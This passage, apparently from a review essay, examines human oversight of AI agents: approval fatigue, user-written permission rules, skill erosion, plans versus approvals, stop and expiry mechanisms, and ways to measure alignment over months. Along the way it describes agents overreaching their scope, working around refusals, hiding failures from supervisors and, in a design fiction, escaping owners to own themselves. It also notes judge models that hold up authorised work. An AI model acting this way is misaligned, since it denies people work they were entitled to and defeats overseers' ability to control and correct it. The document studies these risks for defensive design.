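Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users may supervise the agent just as well as they did before.

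The company also gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the setting to suit them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after 20. Turn length matters too, because someone who interrupts every 15 minutes on average will interrupt a larger share of her turns if they get longer, even if she watches no more closely.

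The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Interruptions also reveal only the problems that people noticed. Suppose experienced users set harder tasks, so the agent went wrong in 30% of their turns, compared with 10% of newcomers' turns. Even if every interruption caught a mistake, newcomers would have caught half of the agent's mistakes and experienced users less than a third.

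Interviews suggest that experienced people, instead of approving each step, put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) covers 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents daily. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One read and approved every line of code, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

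This suggests that people who stop approving each step don't always start monitoring. However, the developers mostly delegated small tasks, which left little to watch, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers.

The agent can also start an exchange. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Its data from other companies' products showed signs of human involvement in 87% of tool requests on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People seem to supervise individual steps least in long, complicated jobs, where they depend most on the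 agent to recognise when it is unsure.

Software is also unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because a developer can test and compare code before releasing it. When Ana checks on Friday, she can still correct her calendar, but she can't take back an email a client read on Tuesday.

### How carefully people approve

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention to approval requests as they accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that people were inattentive, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

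An experiment in the August post tests attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous.

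Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, which gave it a reason to present human review unfavourably. The testers were not risking their own projects, and they may have assumed, correctly, that no command in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

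Approval fatigue would produce a fall like the one from 17% to 5%, but the fall is good evidence of fatigue only if the dangerous command appeared at random times. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The 13.6% figure may not hold for people protecting their own files, but it is low enough to make routine approval a poor safeguard.

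Some approvals fail because the person cannot tell what she is approving, however alert she is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information. The paper's example is a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Since the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often such approvals are harmless.

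People also approve things permanently to avoid further requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About 5% of users of the command-line version had a rule allowing every such command. Another 43% had a rule allowing a program such as Python to run any script, which in practice permits nearly as much. Someone trying to avoid an interruption can thus grant lasting permission for much more than she intended.

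### Letting people write their own rules

People worn down by repeated requests could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting mail and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, while the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

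In one group, each person decided on every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. Before the day began, each person in the third group set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Requests for overreaching actions that people approved |
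|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

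Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which returned the decision to the person during the day. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People couldn't have known this in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. The group also felt as much in control as the other groups did, so Ana's sense of control would be a poor measure of how well she is protected.

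Approval fatigue doesn't explain this well, because the people who wrote rules received fewer requests than the first group and approved more of the overreaching ones. Selection could explain part of the difference, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests it covered. But 31 of the 35 saw the request for the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had also seen it and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the first group. Writing rules may have made people feel protected and so less careful, though Yan's data cannot establish the reason.

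The study also counts any action the assigned task did not require as overreach. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of it. Someone who knowingly approves a $12 insurance policy has authorised it. The approvals show that real people readily let an agent extend its task, unlike the simulated user in AuthorizationBench, who refused every such proposal. They don't show that people got something they didn't want. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money. The researcher also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

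### Does supervising an agent weaken the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good supervision requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the task. An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so she relies on quick judgements. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it, and so has more trouble recognising the unusual cases where her supervision is most needed.

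Training could make tired supervisors even less careful. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success, training rewards whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These encourage less careful approvals, which the developer then uses for the next round of training, so the problem can grow without anyone intending it. An agent that could predict which work its supervisor would not inspect might also learn to leave its failures in that work.

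In Anthropic's data, people interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that experience makes people worse supervisors, which would predict fewer interruptions. But many interruptions required no judgement about the quality of the work. In 17% of all interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help. Only about a third supplied missing context or a correction. If that share also held among experienced users, they interrupted to supply such information in about 3% of turns. The study does not show how many problems they missed.

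The August experiment fits the argument better, but the decline happened within a single session. A tired person can recover overnight, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill. The experiment therefore supports the claim about attention but provides little evidence of lasting harm. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on research into other uses of AI, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

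Two of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each lacked knowledge of a particular piece of work. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because an agent had written the code. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and admitted they couldn't judge it. These cases don't show that the developers' general ability had declined.

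The training loop is also still a hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Cursor's coding model showed that training on users' reactions can teach a model bad habits, but neither case established that tired supervisors were the cause.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, although experienced Claude Code users seem to have adapted by supervising in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that developers cannot rely on preference training to produce such models if the preferences come from people who no longer look closely. This second reply is weaker where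 developers train on tasks whose results software can check.

Researchers could better test the claim of lasting harm by planting harmless errors in the same people's work over several months and comparing how many they caught with how many were caught by people who still did the work by hand. The claim would have good support if the first group caught fewer errors each month, even at the start of a session.

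### What an approval is worth as feedback

Ana's approval authorises an action whether or not she read the request carefully. But her approval, like her silence, shows what she wants only if she would have objected to a bad action.

Suppose that 90% of the agent's proposals suit her and that she mistakenly refuses 1% of those. The table shows what the agent should conclude from her answer. The last two rows use the testers' rates for early and late requests, and the other numbers are invented.

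| Share of bad proposals Ana refuses | Chance that a proposal is good if she approves it | Chance that a proposal is bad if she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.8% | 90% |
| 17% | 91.5% | 65% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 36% |

In the last row, her approval raises the agent's confidence only from 90% to 90.4%. A refusal is still more informative, because it raises the chance that the proposal was bad from 10% to 36%. An agent that assumes she is careful when she is tired will become sure of itself after a few approvals, as with Ana's personal card. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

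An agent can also misuse a refusal by looking for a way around it. After one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the intended limit. If Ana refuses to let the agent pay for a hotel with her personal card, it should not look for another of her cards.

People respond differently to plans. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A yes-or-no answer carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. If p is the share of refusals, an answer carries at most

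−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is about 0.19 bits for a permission request and 0.96 for a plan, so an answer to a plan can tell the agent up to five times as much. It tells the agent less if people answer carelessly, and more if they explain what they want changed.

People may give better feedback on a plan because it shows how the steps fit together. If Ana reads "Take the 7:40 flight on Tuesday, stay near the station and fly home on Wednesday morning", she can object that she wanted to be home for dinner on Tuesday. A request to submit a payment form wouldn't show her that conflict. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changes give people the most information, while most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. Ana also sees the plan before the agent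 has done the work, when changing course is easy, and she has to read it only once.

People may read plans more carefully than individual commands, but the difference between 39% and 3% could also arise because plans contain more mistakes or because people ask for a plan when they are still deciding what they want. Changing a plan also doesn't always improve it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with agents for everyday tasks, users' involvement helped repair flawed plans but could make good ones worse, and it did not reliably calibrate their trust.

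Ana's approval of a plan is also no evidence that the agent followed it. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and judged the result partly by how good the plan had looked.

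## What agent systems need in order to stay aligned

Suppose Ana approves a plan that gets her home for dinner on Tuesday. To know whether the agent kept to the plan, she still needs a report that compares the bookings with it, such as "You land in Madrid at 18:40, and the fare was €30 under your limit." The table below lists this requirement and seven others, with the failure each one addresses, the evidence that it helps, and its drawbacks.

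The evidence is strongest for preserving a user's instructions when the history is summarized, because researchers could vary that factor alone. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared models given the full history, a summary that kept the user's limits, or a summary that omitted them. What the paper calls loss of control occurred in none of the runs where the models could see the limits and in 87% of the runs where they could not. The comparison used four domains in which such failures were common, so 87% is not a typical rate.

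| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions the principal can inspect | The agent fills a gap with a wrong guess | Users of DoubleAgents said that visible rules helped them trust it | Ana has to read them |
| Scope stated apart from the task | The agent completes the task in a way Ana did not authorise | Removing a statement of scope raised overreach by 17.1 points in Qu and colleagues' selected scenarios and by 2.6 in a larger set | Ana has to foresee the limits |
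| Instructions that survive summarisation | A summary omits a rule | Direct tests, including one in which Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of constraints by storing them separately | Outdated rules survive too |
| Editable preferences with an expiry | The agent applies an old preference or turns an exception into a habit | In *TEPA*, a memory that could revoke preferences did far better than one that only added them; this did not test expiry dates | Ana has to renew them |
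| Questions placed where they matter | Costly or unauthorised actions, and approval fatigue | Zhang and colleagues found less overstepping among agents that asked, but only as an association | Interruptions and delay |
| Reports that compare results with constraints | "All set" hides a departure from the instructions | Mainly argument, though software that checked work against rules raised compliance from 54% to 70.1% in Zhou and colleagues' test | Software can check only the constraints someone has stated |
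| A stop that works | The agent carries on after Ana tells it to stop | Reported incidents | Work may stop half-done |
| Authority that lapses when the principal is absent | The agent keeps acting for someone who no longer supervises it | Argument only | Useful work stops while Ana is on holiday |

Software can enforce some of these requirements even if the model doesn't follow them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes authorising only the operations that a user's request implies, down to details such as the payee and the amount. Any other operation opens a permission dialog. If Ana asked the agent to book the 7:40 flight, it could pay that fare but would need her permission to add a seat upgrade.

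A stop command must also reach any assistants the agent has launched, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that withdrawing an agent's permission should also cancel its credentials and any pending actions, but leave the user's own account open. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examines the gap between the controls agent frameworks offer and what those controls enforce, and provides a software gate meant to close it.

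### The five SPEAR principles

Long and Chilton group many of the same requirements under five headings, whose initials spell SPEAR. Their main example is a traveller in New York who asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington.

- **Specification:** the person and the agent establish what she wants. The agent suggests a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between nine and six, and explains its choice of airports. She replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. She has corrected the agent's assumption before it has spent anything.
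- **Process:** the agent decides whether to act, ask, defer or pause. Long and Chilton want this to depend on what she has authorised as well as on how uncertain the agent is. An agent that pays with her personal card may be quite sure that the payment will work.
- **Evaluation:** she can judge the result. "Your flight is confirmed" is little use to her. A better message gives the price, says that the flight lands 30 minutes after her deadline, and offers a button to find an earlier one.
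- **Adaptation:** the agent carries forward what still applies. Her $100 rule about JFK might become a default, even on a later trip when a short taxi ride matters more to her, so the agent asks whether to keep it.
- **Recalibration:** she adjusts what she expects of the agent. After several good bookings, she may read only the summary, or assume that the agent checks baggage fees. Long and Chilton count this as an improvement only if her expectations match what the system can do.

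Nobody has yet tested these proposals as a set. Each one also gives the traveller more to read or answer, which leaves her less time for the others. The exchange about airports is worthwhile for a first trip to Washington, but she would probably find it tedious on her tenth.

### Delegating only what someone can verify

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for people and AI agents who delegate tasks to one another, often in long chains. Under its central rule, "contract-first decomposition", a task is delegated only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps dividing it into smaller tasks until each one can be verified with an available method.

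In Ana's case, "arrange a good trip to Lyon" fails the test. The system could divide it into tasks that software can check: finding a flight under €400 that lands before ten, booking a hotel within a kilometre of the client, and leaving an hour free for lunch. The agreement would also set out the agent's role, its resources and how often it must report.

The rest of the framework adjusts control to what could go wrong:

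- If a step fails and the system can undo it, the system may automatically try another agent. If the step is critical and irreversible, it stops the work or asks a person.
- For routine, reversible tasks, an agent can hold standing permissions. For high-stakes ones, it receives permission only when it needs it and only for that task.
- An agent that passes work on may pass on only the permissions that the smaller task requires.
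- At set points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and ask the person for renewed authority.

Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, low-risk tasks because the overhead of negotiating and checking could exceed the value of the work. They also suggest that an agent put up money before it starts and lose it if someone successfully challenges its work. Ana's agent has no money of its own to lose, but a company that put up the money would have a reason to prevent mistakes.

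The verification rule works best for tasks that have tests, such as programming. Much of Ana's work is a matter of taste, and no test can establish that an email to Luc sounds friendly. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks need a person to say what she values and give repeated feedback. Ana can verify the email by reading it, but then the rule depends on how carefully she reads.

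Checking each booking separately can also miss problems with the bookings as a group. Three bookings could each meet every condition and still give Ana three early starts in one week. She could add a condition about that, but only once she had thought of it. The rule therefore makes stated requirements easier to enforce but doesn't make the instruction complete.

The paper reports no experiment with the framework. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* reports the paper's finding that no existing agent protocol meets all of the framework's requirements. Anthropic's MCP, for example, which connects models to tools, can only grant full access or none. The headline refers to the paper's proposal to give people some tasks that an agent could do, so that they keep the skill to judge its work.

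### Five levels of user involvement

A designer also has to decide how much Ana takes part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as how much its designers intend it to work without the user. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it must consult Ana before each action. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The examples in the last column are invented.

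| User's role | What the agent does | How Ana might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and leaves the planning to the user | She writes a difficult reply and asks for a better opening |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time | She chooses the conference sessions while it finds a hotel |
| Consultant | Plans and works, and asks for the user's preferences and advice | It plans a week of visits and asks which clients come first |
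| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs approval for an important action | It books flights, and asks before accepting an invitation |
| Observer | Works without any input, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off | It files newsletters |

Ana can use several levels at once, which suits her better than one level for everything. The essay proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may work. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after replacing the model.

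To find an agent's level, the essay suggests an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as an observer-level agent. If it fails, a user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions, then giving more help each round until the agent succeeds. This measures how much help the agent needs, not how much say the user wants. An agent that could correctly accept all of Ana's invitations by itself would still be wrong to do so. The essay proposes the levels, the certificates and the evaluation but reports no trial of them.

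### DoubleAgents and its users

DoubleAgents, the seminar-organising agent, is the only one of these four proposals that its designers built and tried out with people. Long and colleagues gave it three parts. A coordination agent keeps track of who has replied, proposes the next step and shows which rule it is following. A dashboard shows the calendar, the messages and which dates still need a speaker. A third part turns the organiser's edits and decisions into written rules, email templates and "stop hooks", situations in which the agent must pause and ask.

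An organiser can test the agent in a simulation before it sends any real email. Language models play the invited speakers, including a famous professor who rarely replies, and each simulated day takes a minute or two. The organiser sees how the agent handles a request to speak by video or a clash of dates, and corrects the agent's rules while mistakes are harmless.

Ten people from the researchers' university used the system in simulation on two consecutive days, for about two and a half hours in all. They filled in questionnaires with scales from 1 to 7.

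| What participants rated | First survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the system | 4.90 | 5.75 |
| Effort | 3.20 | 1.88 |
| Fit between its rules and templates and their values | 5.50 | 6.12 |
| Comfort with letting it plan | about 5 | about 6.5 |
| Comfort with letting it draft emails | about 5.7 | about 6.8 |
| Comfort with letting it draft and send emails | about 3 | about 4.3 |

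The rise in reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the fall in effort was just short of significance (p = 0.054). Participants did not become noticeably more comfortable letting the agent send clarification emails unchecked. These emails deal with situations the rules don't cover, and one participant said they would want to double-check them. Participants called the stop hooks critical because the hooks let them hand over routine work knowing the agent would pause when unsure.

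The study had no comparison group, and people may grow comfortable with any system on the second day of the same task. It also measured how participants felt, not whether the agent's emails were right or whether anyone missed a mistake. People can make fewer corrections because the agent has improved or because they are checking less. One participant said they had edited less because the agent had learned their style. Another planned to spend less time checking replies the next day because the dashboard had proved accurate.

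Two doctoral students then used DoubleAgents to organise three real events, over periods of four to twelve days, and approved every action themselves. They found it useful, but real invitees raised matters that had not come up in rehearsal, so the rules learned there carried over only in part. One organiser went back to the simulation to prepare for these matters.

Long and colleagues also tested how well the agent recognised when to ask the organiser. Across 100 scenarios, it judged correctly 93% of the time when it could see the current rules and some examples, and 79% of the time with neither. Even with both, it would sometimes ask needlessly or go ahead when it should have asked.

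### When nobody is supervising

Every proposal so far relies on a principal being available to answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid when given but becomes stale, excessive or unclear as the work goes on. An expiry date on the agent's login credentials solves only part of this problem, because the credentials may outlast the task or expire mid-task.

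*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates long-term permission from the power to act. The principal signs a standing delegation that names the agent, limits what it may do and how often it may run, and sets a fixed end date. The software uses this delegation to issue a short-lived permission for each round of work, and the agent cannot act on the delegation alone. If Ana signed a delegation that ended on 30 September and then forgot about it, the agent would receive no new permissions in October.

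A lapse can also do harm. If Ana spent a month in hospital, she would want the agent to cancel refundable flights before the deadline, though not to accept invitations for the autumn. A well-designed lapse could still let the agent take a few protective actions, including messaging a colleague she had named.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, August 2026), a work of design fiction, describes agents that permanently lose their owners. The agents run on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly and that nobody can shut down. Each agent holds its own money and pays for its own computing. If its owner dies or loses the access keys, the agent goes on trading, but nobody monitors or corrects it. The paper calls such agents "feralized", after domestic animals that return to the wild. In its account, the owners' purposes gradually stop guiding the agents, which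 keep whatever behaviour earns enough to cover their costs.

Their fictional remedy is a technical standard dated 2035, which requires each agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then describe how it could fail. Criminals bribe witnesses to certify that a living owner is dead, then take her agents. An heir has a motive to murder the owner. An agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, creates a false human heir, and gains ownership of itself through that heir. Each fix adds another check on who is human, which makes a false human identity more valuable.

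The premise has a factual basis because the project Spore.fun has run agents with their own wallets since 2024. The rest is speculation, with no estimate of how likely it is. Hu and Fangting also assume that the abandoned agent keeps changing as new models replace old ones and its memories build up. An agent with a fixed model and a simple job, such as paying the same bill each month, might do exactly what its owner wanted for years after her death. Its behaviour would not have drifted, but no one would be left whose wishes could change. Ana's agent runs on a company's servers and spends from a card that a bank can block, so an end date would be enough to stop it.

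### Where the requirements conflict

#### More questions, less attention

Asking extra questions prevents some unauthorised actions, but people answer less carefully as the questions accumulate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent requests also lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals, so a system that asks more can end up with fewer limits. Many of the extra questions may also be unnecessary. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study in which models judging proposed actions held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

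#### More memory, more stale preferences

Expiry dates turn stale preferences into questions, so their timing matters. A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose that a review of a stored preference costs Ana c, that the preference changes with a small probability λ in any week, and that following the old one costs her s a week. If she reviews it every T weeks, a change lasts T/2 weeks on average before she corrects it. The weekly cost is then

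c/T + λsT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λs).

With invented values of €1 for c, €5 for s and 2% for λ, she should review the preference about every four and a half weeks. Some preferences last much longer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that a description of ideal AI behaviour they had written roughly 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. If preferences change at a constant rate, that is about 0.09% a week, and the best interval is 21 weeks. But these people had written about general principles, and seeing their old answer before judging it may have made it easy to agree. Ana's taste in flights could change much faster.

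If Ana is tired and notices only half of the outdated preferences she reviews, a change goes unnoticed three times as long on average, and the formula gives a review interval of 2.6 weeks. More frequent reviews would tire her further. It would be better for the agent to ask about a preference when something relevant happens, such as when the company card starts working again, and to leave the rest for an occasional review of the whole list.

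#### More adaptation, more influence

An agent that has learned that Ana likes direct flights may show her nothing else. Each time she accepts one, the agent's record of that preference gets stronger. The agent could occasionally include a connecting flight, but this takes up her attention and also influences her. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar tension between offering patients help and preserving their independence. It recommends repeatedly asking people about their trust, competence and autonomy, because these can't be determined from behavior alone.

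### Measuring alignment over months

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises current training methods for considering only people's immediate preferences, and calls for data that follow the same people for longer. *DelegateEval* (2026) likewise proposes to examine whether an agent keeps its commitments through later tasks and feedback. For one principal and her agent, four measures cover most of the failures in the table of requirements:

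- **Repeated corrections** concern something she has already told the agent. They indicate that it forgot the point or failed to apply it.
- **Unauthorised actions** are those in the log that fall outside the agent's scope of authority, whether or not she minded them.
- **Stale preferences applied** are decisions that followed a preference after she had changed it.
- **Planted checks** are harmless tests with a known right answer. They can test the agent or the person.

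A planted check on the agent can follow the three-part contract that Zhang and colleagues use in AuthorizationBench. For example, the instruction is to handle the mail, completing the task means asking Ana about a test invitation, and the unauthorised action is accepting it. A check on Ana is a deliberate mistake in a draft that the software will never send. She should agree to such checks beforehand. The software must keep her corrections of planted mistakes out of the agent's memory, or the agent will learn from errors it did not make.

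Planted mistakes help to interpret the number of corrections. If the agent makes N decisions, gets a share e of them wrong, and Ana notices and corrects a share d of the mistakes, she makes

C = N × e × d

corrections. C falls if the agent improves, if she stops looking, or if she delegates less. Suppose the agent makes 100 decisions, 16 of them wrong, and she corrects 12. If her corrections later fall to three, the agent may be making only four mistakes, or it may still be making 16 while she catches fewer than one in five. The share of planted mistakes she catches gives an estimate of d, and from this one can estimate e.

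Later judgements, such as the second ratings that Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected, capture information that these counts miss. But their system doesn't determine which rating is right, and Kanwal and Tran point out that a person's judgement of a past decision depends on when they make it. Ana might approve of a cheap late flight in May and regret it in September.

### Eight weeks with Ana's agent

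Suppose Ana tries these measures for eight weeks from early May. The agent makes 100 decisions every two weeks, and the software adds eight planted mistakes. Every second Friday, she spends half an hour comparing the log with her list of rules and noting any preference that has changed. All the numbers are invented.

| Weeks | Corrections | Repeated corrections | Planted mistakes caught | Estimated real mistakes | Unauthorised actions | Stale preferences applied |
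|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 12 | 3 | 6 of 8 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 6 | 1 | 6 of 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–6 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 8 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 7–8 | 6 | 0 | 6 of 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's corrections fall until week six and then rise, but the other columns suggest that corrections alone don't show whether the agent is improving. In weeks three and four, she makes half as many corrections while catching as many planted mistakes as before, so the agent has probably learned something. In weeks five and six, she has a deadline and skims. Her corrections halve again, but she also misses most of the planted mistakes.

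Her Friday review then turns up two problems. The agent has accepted four invitations without asking because a summary omitted her rule. The company restores the rule and stores it separately from the history. The agent has also booked two cheap late returns after Ana decided she wanted to be home for dinner. She had told her family but not the agent, so she adds dinner at home to her preferences. Her corrections double in the last two weeks because she is reading properly again, although the agent is probably making fewer mistakes.

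The estimates are rough because catching two of eight planted mistakes is compatible with a true catch rate of about 3% to 65%. Ana's three corrections in weeks five and six could therefore represent as few as five real mistakes. More planted mistakes would narrow the range, but they would also use up some of the attention they are meant to measure. A company could combine results from thousands of users to learn whether people in general had stopped checking, but not whether Ana had. The four invitations and two late flights are firmer evidence because she found them in the log instead of estimating them.

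None of the columns would show whether the agent had changed what Ana likes. She could check whether her preferences had changed by ranking the same ten itineraries in week one and again in week eight, without looking at her first ranking. A different ranking would show that they had changed, but not whether the agent was the cause.
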